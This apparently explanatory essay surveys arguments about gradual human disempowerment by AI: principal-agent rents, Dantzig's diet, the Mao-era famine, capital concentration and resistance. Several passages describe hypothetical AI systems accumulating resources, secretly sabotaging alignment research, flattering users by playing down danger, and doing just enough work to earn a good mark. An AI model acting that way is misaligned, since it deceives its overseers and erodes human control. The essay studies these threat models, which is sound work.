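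Another defence is that some dangers can be confirmed only when it is too late. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether AI will cause extinction, but they point out that nobody should test the idea directly unless they are already confident it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if it is real. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the forces behind such a catastrophe. Their analysis covers a single misaligned AI with unlimited power to optimise, but they expect risks that arise from society as a whole to be about as hard to study formally.

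This defence suits a sudden takeover better than a slow failure. A process with many steps gives observers many chances to notice a problem, just as a dam that erodes from within usually leaks muddy water before it breaks. Defenders may insist that clear signs will appear only after the loss has become permanent, but they need to give reasons for this extra claim. Christiano's view that the whole period might last only a year or two is one such reason, but it makes the failure he describes much faster as well as harder to test in advance.

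### How confident can anyone be?

If most observations so far were about equally likely whether or not the slow-failure stories are true, they should barely change anyone's estimate. A reader who began at 10% can't reach 90% by listing ordinary troubles, because that would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81. That is roughly two independent signs as strong as governments being unable to withdraw an AI system, or eighteen as weak as falling trust. A critic who began at 10% also can't drop to 1% just because no catastrophe has happened yet, since that would take evidence eleven times more likely if the stories are false than if they are true.

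People who hold either extreme therefore started far from 10% or have stronger evidence. Barnett and his co-authors start from cars, planes and electricity, which engineers made safer by fixing problems as they appeared. Many who fear AI start from the idea that it is dangerous to build something more capable than its makers. Someone worried about slow failure might start from states that stopped needing their citizens' taxes and listened to them less. People can argue about where to start, and a good argument can change someone's estimate without any new observation. But it is hard to see how any of these comparisons could justify near-certainty about a situation nobody has faced.

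People can still act on an uncertain estimate. S.K. argued that if superintelligent AI had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, building it would be a bad idea until the danger was negligible. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely than that. But insurance is cheap, while holding back AI could mean the deaths of people it might have saved. So it matters a great deal whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and people can't work out which figure is closer from early signs that look like ordinary trouble.

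## Are these the old problems of markets and bureaucracies under a new name?

Companies and government departments have pursued bad proxies for centuries, and people have usually managed to correct them. If slow-failure stories describe the same thing, that history is a better guide to the risk than early signs are, but it may mislead if AI changes something important. Christiano never claimed that his concerns were new, so the objection that these problems are old doesn't refute him by itself. Critics also mean different things by this objection, and some versions of it make the stories more worrying.

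### Is the fear of AI really a fear of capitalism?

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation so that it can cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies behave in a similar way. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He concluded that the fears were probably sincere, but that they reflected technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue more than any real threat. This is a narrower point than the claim people often credit to him, that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism.

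The better-known wording comes from a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in which Chiang said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He explained that people are afraid of how capitalism will use technology against them. This is much closer to a slow-failure story than to an objection, because in the measured-goals story corporations use AI to manipulate consumers and capture regulators.

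Scott Alexander replied to the essay on Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations resemble the AI that people fear, because both pursue one goal and ignore most of what people value. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. He argued that this resemblance isn't evidence against the danger, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars isn't evidence that fusion plants will never exist. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the worry before Silicon Valley companies took an interest.

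Alexander is right that the fear of AI could be correct even if every technologist who holds it is really thinking of his own company. But a concession in Chiang's essay matters more for the slow stories. Chiang wrote that corporations "don't operate autonomously", and that the people in charge of them are presumably able to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, though he thought capitalism discouraged them from doing so. Executives can ignore that discouragement, but a company that ran without executives would lose even this weak check.

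### Slow AIs and social technologies

Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, took the comparison further. In a talk in Leipzig in December 2017, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, pursue goals, and can replace any employee who stops being useful, including the chief executive. All companies share the goal of bringing in revenue, whatever they make, because they need it to survive. His main example was the car industry and the oil companies, road builders and insurers around it, which together kill about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. The economist Brad DeLong has since extended Stross's label to markets, bureaucracies and democracies in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025).

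Stross meant the comparison as a warning. He doubted that human-like AI would arrive soon, but he thought governments already struggled to control companies that lobby and bribe. He expected them to do worse against true AIs, which would change too fast for the law. He did credit regulation with making cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard.

Stross's account also creates a problem for the gradual disempowerment thesis. He thought corporations had already captured democratic governments and that people were living in a world shaped by the needs of these "slow AIs". Yet by his account, corporations relied entirely on human staff for their first century and a half. If he is right, institutions can escape people's control while still depending on their work. Implicit alignment would then protect people much less than Kulveit and colleagues think, and AI would remove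 a protection that was never very strong. The large gains in income and life expectancy over the same period suggest that Stross exaggerated, but the thesis holds only if he exaggerated a lot.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi offered a more academic version in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), which presented markets and bureaucracies as much older cousins of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) explained the resemblance in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. A price compresses a great deal of information about supply and demand into one number, so a baker can decide how much flour to buy without knowing anything about the wheat harvest. An election result or a GDP figure does something similar. These summaries leave things out, which can do damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis,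 central banks steered by a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building. Language models, on this view, summarise human writing in much the same way.

Farrell and colleagues write that comparing AI to print, markets and bureaucracies "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact, because those technologies helped transform societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Critics of AI risk could still easily read the comparison as a reason to relax. Farrell and colleagues add that the institutions that made the earlier technologies safer, such as libel laws and deposit insurance, took sustained effort to create. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell offers the idea as a way to build on Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", which also allows for sweeping consequences.

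In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues objected to treating large models as intelligent agents in the making, and set aside AI systems that act more like agents as a separate and still hypothetical question. That question has since become much less hypothetical. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that navigate the internet independently and carry out complex tasks "with only limited human involvement". Slow-failure stories are about systems like these, so the comparison with libraries and price lists covers only part of what those stories predict.

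### Do cleverer agents cost their employers more?

The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds. In 2019 he published *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, as a reply to Christiano, arguing that economists had been studying this kind of problem for decades. They call the person who needs something done the principal and the person she pays to do it the agent. For example, a landlord who lives abroad and hires a manager to run her building can't see everything he does, so he can overcharge her for repairs and keep the difference. Economists call such extra earnings agency rents.

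Hanson thought it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the work agents do, though people sometimes summarise him as saying that cleverer agents won't cause larger losses. If a landlord's building brings in 100 a year and the manager skims 10, a cleverer manager might bring in 200 and skim 20, leaving the landlord with 180 instead of 90. Hanson understood Christiano to be predicting that AI agents would take so much that people ended up worse off, as if the new manager brought in 200 and kept 150. He knew of nothing in the economic literature to support that. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet their models typically produce modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

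Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. Ordinary rents are enough, because the harm comes later, when AI systems have accumulated enough to have more influence over the future than people do.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose people own 90% of the world's wealth, and AI systems have acquired the other 10% through ordinary rents. People's wealth grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems spend little and reinvest the rest, so theirs grows by 10%. After 34 years the AI systems own more than half of the wealth, even though people are about 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start. Each year's accounts look fine to the landlord, so Hanson's point about proportional losses doesn't rule the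 story out. Carlier and Davidson also said it wasn't totally clear to them why people should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount they have.

This example depends on AI systems keeping what they earn. Hanson compared AI to slaves, whose owners took most of what they produced above subsistence. He and Christiano agreed that only agency rents could make AI systems rich, because the owners would take the rest. Economic theory doesn't guarantee these rents. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents *will* get some, but changed this to *could* after Wei Dai pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets nothing extra. They also noted that some AI systems stop running when a task ends and would find it hard to save anything. Christiano's influence-seeking story therefore requires AI systems that last or can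 pass resources on to their successors.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that the existing models could settle much. They searched the literature and consulted several economists who work on contracts, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a lot, and most models assume that courts will enforce the contract. Hanson replied that this complaint applies to any theory, since every theory simplifies. That is a fair answer to the general complaint, but a weaker one to the lack of models in which the principal is much less capable than her agent, because that is the case in dispute.

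Hanson's list of what makes agents harder to manage is more useful here than the average result. Agents cause more trouble when principals can't see what they do, when the results are hard to judge, when few others could replace them, and when they can easily coordinate. AI would probably make some of these problems worse and others better. Thousands of copies of one system might coordinate more easily than rival human managers, and people might not be able to follow their work. But a system that anyone can copy is easy to replace, and Carlier and Davidson thought competition between AI systems could keep rents low.

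In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's imaginary monarch with historical examples. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, who became king of Ayutthaya at ten, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find small losses because they mostly study agents in places where institutions punish serious betrayal. He didn't think people could count on institutions to catch powerful AI agents.

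A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked his examples from a list of deposed children, and that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If advisers overthrew adults just as often, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser might not explain why advisers were dangerous. Nobody in the discussion counted how often each happened, but a historian could, and the result would be one of the few available tests of whether weak principals suffer more from capable agents.

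### Dantzig's diet

Grue_Slinky's 2019 critique of Christiano used a smaller historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to problems with many limits, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. He later used it to plan his own diet. After carefully collecting the data, he told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed, starting with supper that night.

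The computer's diet plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky argued that people generally try new tools on everything, quickly notice where they don't work, and stop using them there. Someone in 1950 might have worried that computers, which could only handle numbers, would make people forget about love, honour and justice, but people mostly used computers for the problems they wanted to solve. Carlier and Davidson reported a broader argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, and life has got better.

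Garfinkel's point is stronger because it covers two centuries. It counts against any version of the measured-goals story in which better optimisation of proxies makes people poorer or sicker. It is weaker evidence against a version in which people get richer but lose influence, because health and income don't measure influence.

The diet example has a more obvious weakness, because anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a bad diet. Christiano's examples are failures that stay hidden for years, such as advisers who make investors believe that their money is doing good. One commenter on the critique added that Dantzig could ignore his computer's recommendations, so he could experiment with almost no risk. Newer systems act on the world directly, and they make subtler mistakes. Dantzig might have taken longer to give up on his computer if it had also bought and cooked his food and reported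 that he was healthy.

The same commenter thought this might already have happened. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that social media algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had learnt to make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. Russell exaggerated the harm when he blamed the algorithms for destroying the EU, NATO and democracy, since all three still exist. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reportedly said that Facebook had changed its system some time before. If both were right about the algorithm, people noticed the bad proxy and replaced it, as Grue_Slinky would predict, but only after millions of people had used it.

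### What would AI change?

Shah replied to the Dantzig example that history offers little precedent for an economy past his 90% threshold. This answers Grue_Slinky, but it means conceding that everything so far, including social media, is an old kind of problem. Shah didn't explain why he chose 90%, and a single percentage may be the wrong measure.

People's ability to correct mistakes probably depends more on which work AI does than on how much. If AI did 90% of the work in an economy, but people still inspected the results and decided which systems to replace, they could still do what Dantzig did. If AI did only 30% of the work, but that included auditing accounts, inspecting factories and writing the reports that ministers read, people might fail to notice a bad proxy long before AI reached Shah's threshold. It would be useful to track the share of checking that people still do, as well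 as AI's share of the economy.

Defenders also say that AI acts with less review than older tools. This is true, but the difference is one of degree. Software already makes some trading and logistics decisions without anyone approving each one. A company could have staff approve more of them, but it might lose business to a rival that didn't, so the argument about review depends on the argument about competition.

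The strongest reason to think AI is different is that it can replace the people inside institutions. Shalizi (2023), a critic of AI alarm, wrote that language models take in the products of human intelligence, but markets, corporations and states also run on human beings. A company that wants to dump poison in a river needs someone to drive the lorry, and the driver might refuse or tell a journalist. Stross would reply that the company can hire another driver, just as a body replaces its cells. But that is hard to do if most drivers refuse, and software that obeyed its owner would never refuse.

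Nobody has measured how much the state's dependence on people protects them. Kulveit and colleagues say this protection is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That makes their claim plausible but hard to check. One way to judge it is to look at a disaster that happened while the state still depended on people for almost everything.

### The harvests that existed only on paper

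Chinese officials have long worked to targets, as Farrell and Shalizi discuss in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The central government rewards or sidelines provincial officials partly according to whether official figures show their province's GDP rising. Those officials find ways to improve the figures without improving the economy, and their superiors look for figures that are harder to fake. Farrell and Shalizi expect this game to continue if leaders start to rely on AI-written reports, because junior officials can influence the documents that the AI draws on.

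The same kind of game had a terrible result under Mao. Provincial statistics systematically exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain according to those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death.

This example already contains most of the measured-goals story. The leaders used a proxy because they couldn't see the fields themselves. Officials learnt to satisfy the proxy, and the reports looked best where the pressure to please was greatest. No AI was involved, so this part of the slow-failure story does describe an old problem. That isn't reassuring, since the old problem caused one of the worst famines in history.

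The famine differs from the AI stories in how it ended. Village officials could see that people were starving, so any leader willing to listen could have found out. The state also needed peasants to grow grain for its cities and army. In the early 1960s the leadership backed away from the policies that had caused the famine. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful systems in the past always faced such a limit, because they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

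A state with automated farms wouldn't face that limit. If machines grew, measured and reported the grain, a province could lose its people and still produce a harvest, and there might be no local official who knew the figures were false. So AI might make such a disaster much less likely to stop, while changing little about how it begins.

The famine also shows how slowly the older protection worked. China depended on its peasants about as much as any state could, and millions of them still died before the government changed course. Implicit alignment limits how long an institution can neglect people, but the limit can be very loose. This weakens the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Free elections, independent courts and a free press, which Mao's China lacked, may protect people more than that need does, and AI doesn't automatically remove them.

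### If the problem really is old

If the critics are right that AI only makes a familiar problem faster and larger, then we already know many of the remedies, such as audits, regulation and competition. Whether those remedies still work depends largely on speed. Stross gave the example of Uber, which expanded around the world for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that it was a taxi service. In eight years, a harm that grows by 10% a year roughly doubles, while one that doubles every year grows 256-fold. In the second case, a ruling after eight years comes when the harm has become very hard to undo.

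The objection also fits poorly with Hanson's view that it was too early to work on the problem, just as it would have been too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. If AI agents will cause the same trouble that human agents cause, the trouble already exists, and people can study it and improve the remedies without knowing what future AI will look like. Kolt does this by applying the law and economics of agency to present AI systems.

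One commenter on Alexander's post made a similar point about Chiang. He argued that the companies most likely to build powerful AI care mainly about money, so making them care about other things would also make AI safer. Readers who blame capitalism and those who worry about AI itself could therefore support some of the same laws, though they would probably disagree about what to do once the companies no longer needed staff.

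## Would a slow failure disempower everyone, or only concentrate power?

Even if AI replaced workers and soldiers, companies would still have owners and states would still have heads of government. Kulveit and colleagues expect these people to lose control along with everyone else. Tom Davidson disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with their paper. He thinks the convincing versions of their thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control.

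Davidson had not heard a slow-failure story in which everyone loses power without misaligned AI and which is about as plausible as two dangers people already worry about, AI systems that seek power and people who use AI to stage a coup. He accepted that everyone could lose power even after developers had solved alignment, but guessed that this was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe due to misaligned AI. If those had a 20% chance, everyone losing power despite solved alignment would have about a 2% chance. He offered no calculation, so the estimate is little more than a ranking of the dangers. One of the paper's co-authors objected in the comments that a danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his wording.

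### Who gets the income when wages disappear?

Kulveit and colleagues expect households to lose their influence over the economy when they lose their wages. Davidson replies that if AI systems earn nothing, all income still goes to people, because they own the companies, land and machines. All of it would be capital income (profits, rents and interest).

The law might let AI systems earn wages, but Davidson expects those wages to fall to roughly the cost of their computing power, because developers can quickly make more copies. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax the extra income and give the money to people. A commenter pointed out that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and build a lasting lead. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of computing power.

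To see what his argument does and doesn't guarantee, suppose 100 people have a combined yearly income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. Everyone earns the same wage, but ten people own 90% of the capital. AI then takes over all the work, output triples, and nobody buys or sells capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 90 who own little | 54 | 0 |
| Capital income of the 90 | 4 | 30 |
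| Wages of the 10 who own most | 6 | 0 |
| Capital income of the 10 | 36 | 270 |
| Income of all 100 people | 100 | 300 |
| Share that goes to the 90 | 58% | 10% |

People still receive all the income, and there is three times as much of it. But the 90 now get 30 instead of 58, and anyone among them who owns nothing gets no income. The economy would have to grow to almost six times its original size for the 90 to be as well off as before, and even then the other ten would do 90% of the spending.

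Davidson accepts that the economics points strongly towards concentration of this kind. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, describes how this concentration could become permanent. The essay concludes that, with full automation and a stable world, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich became unprecedentedly generous.

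Defenders of the thesis doubt that owning capital would protect even the ten. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Farmland had fairly steady returns, while factories and railways were riskier but could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the aristocrats. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital too, perhaps including ownership of AI systems, and the people who own today's companies may not own those.

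Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper, cited this essay in his reply to Davidson. Davidson answered that people wouldn't have to pick the winners themselves, because AI systems could invest for them. Another commenter noted that the law barred most people in the US and Canada from buying into the leading private AI companies. Davidson thought this rule favoured whichever humans were allowed to invest, since it would presumably bar most AI systems too.

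The aristocracy is a good precedent for owners losing their lead, though aristocrats lost theirs to other people. Bankers and mill owners could own property, sign contracts and sit in parliament, but AI systems can't do any of these things in their own right. Unless AI systems gain such rights, or direct the new capital while people own it only in name, the comparison doesn't support the claim that humans would lose control.

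Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now, since property already relies entirely on the state to enforce it. A commenter replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In the example, the 90 would all be in the pensioner's position. That would make them much more vulnerable, but probably to the people who control the state.

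### Does the customer still decide?

The paper also warns that AI systems could come to produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson thinks the buyers matter more than the producers, because films and ideologies have to appeal to people if people have nearly all the money. He expects some people to fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as he thinks already happens on TikTok. But he also expects them to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are thriving. He says this doesn't prove that culture will stay healthy.

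Kulveit thought this leaned too heavily on economics. Economists usually take people's tastes as given, but people get many of their tastes from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of that culture influences what people want to buy. His example was right-wing American discussion on Twitter. People in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts there for the small sums the posts earn, and he said they influence even Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that the example leaves out that people will own the AI systems that make the content. But people who own shares in a clickbait company mostly want it to make money, so their ownership may do little to make the clickbait less harmful.

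A commenter on Davidson's post gave a better reason for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, because witty writers were rare and the aristocracy's defenders were much duller. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, a group with 1% of the funding might produce content about as engaging as that of a group with 99%, and readers would choose whichever message they preferred. This assumes that extra money soon stops making content more persuasive, which researchers could test. It also assumes that readers would prefer the message that keeps them in control, but they might prefer flattery.

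### Could presidents and chief executives lose control too?

Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doesn't see why the leaders themselves would lose power.

By Davidson's count, only a small number of countries and AI companies matter, and a few dozen people control them. If alignment works, each of these people can have a truthful adviser far cleverer than any human, which would warn them that their current course leads to disaster. They would also deal with each other repeatedly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated. Over many rounds they can cooperate, because anyone who cheats can expect the other to retaliate. Davidson found it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would fail to save themselves.

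Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people control such institutions, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a real say in the taxes and could spend the money. The present king has neither power. Similarly, an AI system loyal to the US government as a whole might leave officials approving whatever it proposed. One loyal to the president personally would create a dictatorship, which Kulveit expected both citizens and the state to resist.

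Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. This looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest. The king's powers also passed to ministers and members of Parliament, so humans still held them.

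The better argument that a slow failure would disempower everyone is about competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, partly in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that AI systems would ever band together against people. Mowshowitz answers that they wouldn't need to. He argues that whoever gives an AI system a goal and lets it gather resources on its own will beat a rival who stops to approve each step, so companies and governments will have to take people out of their decisions or lose. He also expects people to choose to set many AI systems free, as independent economic actors that no human owns.

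Davidson argues that an owner can let AI systems run her business unsupervised and still keep the profits, so competition gives her a reason to stop supervising but no reason to give up ownership. The outcome then depends on how much it slows her down to make sure the AI systems will eventually hand over the profits. If it delays her once, leaving her 10% smaller than her rival, and both companies then grow equally fast, she stays 10% smaller. If it slows her every year, so that she grows by 25% a year and her rival by 30%, the rival is about seven times her size after 50 years. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the case for everyone losing power depends heavily on the second.

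Competition could also push leaders into short-sighted bargains. One co-author imagined leaders who accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI systems take over and do as they please. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, who need power now if they want any later. No AI system in this story has to disobey anyone, and a leader might accept the bargain even after a truthful adviser described it accurately.

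### Davidson's strongest version

Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. In this scenario, the AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power, and they spend some resources on ends that are worthless to people.

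These systems are useful, so people who deploy them get ahead of people who don't, and they come to believe things that justify what they are doing. They say that an AI that wants to make paperclips may be putting the resources to good use, or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI products that play down the danger, so companies gradually stop offering ones that are truthful about it. People who see what is happening disapprove of AI companies and run fewer of them, so their share of the economy shrinks. Those who join in anyway tend to change their minds to feel better about it. Eventually, someone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give her a tiny share of the benefit and take more than 99% for their own ends.

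The leaders don't stop this because there are hundreds of them, they aren't going to die, and they believe nothing is being lost. Agreements between countries fail because each would have to inspect the other's AI, and neither will let a foreign AI see its secrets.

This version fills one gap in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because it describes how people could own everything and still lose it. Davidson noted that it is close to Christiano's measured-goals story, with somewhat better-behaved AI. He still thought change on this scale unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and he expected people to live much longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die. Davidson also expected fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier.

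Davidson also doubted that AI could stay moderately misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research. If the AIs were trustworthy enough to make some progress, each generation would help improve the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. This argument is fairly strong, but it assumes that somebody pays for the research and wants the result, while customers in Davidson's own story increasingly want neither the research nor its result.

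He also considered a version of the story in which alignment is solved. Developers could build truthful AI but sell flattering systems because customers prefer them, and eventually deceive themselves too. He thought this version was coherent but not a large danger, since employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and companies could use truthful systems internally.

### Is handing over decisions bad in itself?

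Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a better-informed system that shared their aims might give them more of what they want. He compares leaving the big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

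How reassuring this is depends on whether people can take the power back. Somebody who gives a lawyer control of her finances hasn't lost much if she can dismiss him next month, but if she can never dismiss him, she needs to be almost certain of his loyalty before she signs. Davidson's case assumes strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, and he agreed in the comments that people should perhaps demand more than an absence of power-seeking before handing power to AI. Some people would object even then, because they value governing themselves as well as being governed well.

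Another defence of relative disempowerment doesn't assume that AI is aligned. A comment on Millidge's essay pointed out that many individual aristocrats probably gained from industrialisation even as their class declined, and that some became industrialists. In the same way, people might grow richer by trading with AI systems that have different aims, while their share of power shrinks. People who take this view add that AI systems may matter morally, in which case their gains would count too, much as most people now count the gains of ordinary families when they judge the decline of the aristocracy.

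The trade argument depends on the law continuing to protect people who have become weak. Retirees live safely among stronger, more productive people, but those people expect to grow old and often have parents who already are. AI systems would have neither reason to uphold those laws. The moral argument avoids this problem, but it applies only if the systems that gain power have experiences or interests that matter, and nobody knows how to establish that. In Davidson's strongest version, what the AI systems do with the resources is worthless.

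### What the dispute decides

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment mostly leads to two known dangers, misaligned AI and concentrated power, and people who work on those dangers are already working on most of it. He also thinks that much of the response can wait until the process is under way. The co-authors have given good reasons to doubt that owners will understand or supervise what they own, but they have made a weaker case that every owner and leader would lose control even when AI systems reliably do what those people want.

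Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit said his thesis holds if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that it fails if the word means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection. But Davidson said he would worry much less even at Kulveit's lower standard, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle the disagreement.

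How people lose power still matters, because the remedies differ. A law that stops a president from turning AI soldiers on parliament would not help the 90 people in the example, who lose their influence without anyone breaking a rule. Davidson acknowledges that this mechanism is new, since the elites don't have to seize anything and can let markets run. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, warns that even with alignment solved, AI could produce states that don't answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier tyranny. Most people would then be about as powerless as in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

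Concentration might also come first and make a wider loss more likely. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about life after AI can do all human work, describes a static society with a locked-in ruling caste, whose members have less reason to care about everyone else. Fewer people would then be in a position to object if the caste began to hand its own decisions to AI too. But a small caste could coordinate more easily to keep control, and Davidson found it hardest to argue for the last step, in which the rulers themselves lose power.

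## Would a slow failure leave time to adapt?

The leaders in Davidson's account have truthful advisers and strong reasons to keep control, but they also need time to act, which a slow failure should give them. A coup or a sudden AI takeover could be over before anyone organised a defence, so people have to prepare for those in advance. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can study slow problems as they appear, when they will understand them far better than they can now.

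### Repairs along the way

Davidson expects people to have powerful AI to help them with these problems, unless the AI is secretly sabotaging the work. He also expects people to become more motivated as the harm grows, since everyone would want to stop a process that was ruining everyone. His notes suggest that the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI, giving the money to citizens, making them invest it, and letting them spend only the interest. Someone with 500,000 invested at 4% would receive 20,000 a year, and the state wouldn't have to decide each year whether to pay them.

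A government could adopt this plan when wages began to fall, without having predicted when that would happen. But workers could win it more easily while companies still needed them, because they could strike for it. Davidson takes into account how badly people would want a remedy as their situation worsened, while Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would still have the means to get one.

Davidson's argument that AI wouldn't stay moderately misaligned for long also relies on having enough time. He imagines millions of AI researchers thinking over 100 times faster than people and working for years while the failure unfolds. But he also considers AI that wants only a good mark for its current task and does just enough alignment research to earn one. He thinks people would probably notice, because a system that already has its mark has no reason to hide what it did. He is less sure whether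 people would then align the systems properly, accidentally create power-seeking ones, or fail to change much.

Davidson also concedes that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable, in which case those researchers might only keep pace. One of the paper's co-authors expected a more ordinary obstacle, cost. Suppose a well-aligned system costs a delivery company 20% more to run than a slightly misaligned one. If its rivals choose the cheaper system, the company may have to do the same, even though everyone knows how to build the better one. A law could make every company pay the extra 20%, but only if governments can act in time and, where companies compete across borders, together.

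### Resistance and conflict

People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same. He argues that they leave out negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a room that is too warm. In their scenarios, he says, people mostly watch while society slides towards catastrophe.

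His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. Protesters have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and others have tried to corrupt the data that companies train on. Unions have bargained and gone on strike over AI, as the Writers Guild of America did in 2023. Many of the workers at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

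Jedlička thinks opposing blocs could form. People who earn their living from AI would defend it, and people who had lost jobs or independence to it would oppose it. AI companions could widen the split, since some users would grow attached to them and others would resent being steered by a machine.

These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the machines kept spreading. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The writers won limits on AI use, but the studios still needed writers. Strikes are a form of negative feedback that depends on employers needing workers, and AI might end that need. Votes and lawsuits depend on it less directly, and so do riots, unless the police are automated too.

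His charge is also a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss votes, strikes and boycotts, but expect them to lose force. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes riots and war, though they only speed up the collapse. Neither account examines how hard people would push back while they still could. If most people resisted while companies and governments still needed them, the process might stop early.

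Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", a break in the course of society that happens because people expect a drastic change in AI, whether or not that change comes. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and so make it fail. Fear of AI could also have the opposite effect, if it led people to restrict AI so firmly that the disaster never came. The warning would then have been useful, even though it would seem to have been wrong.

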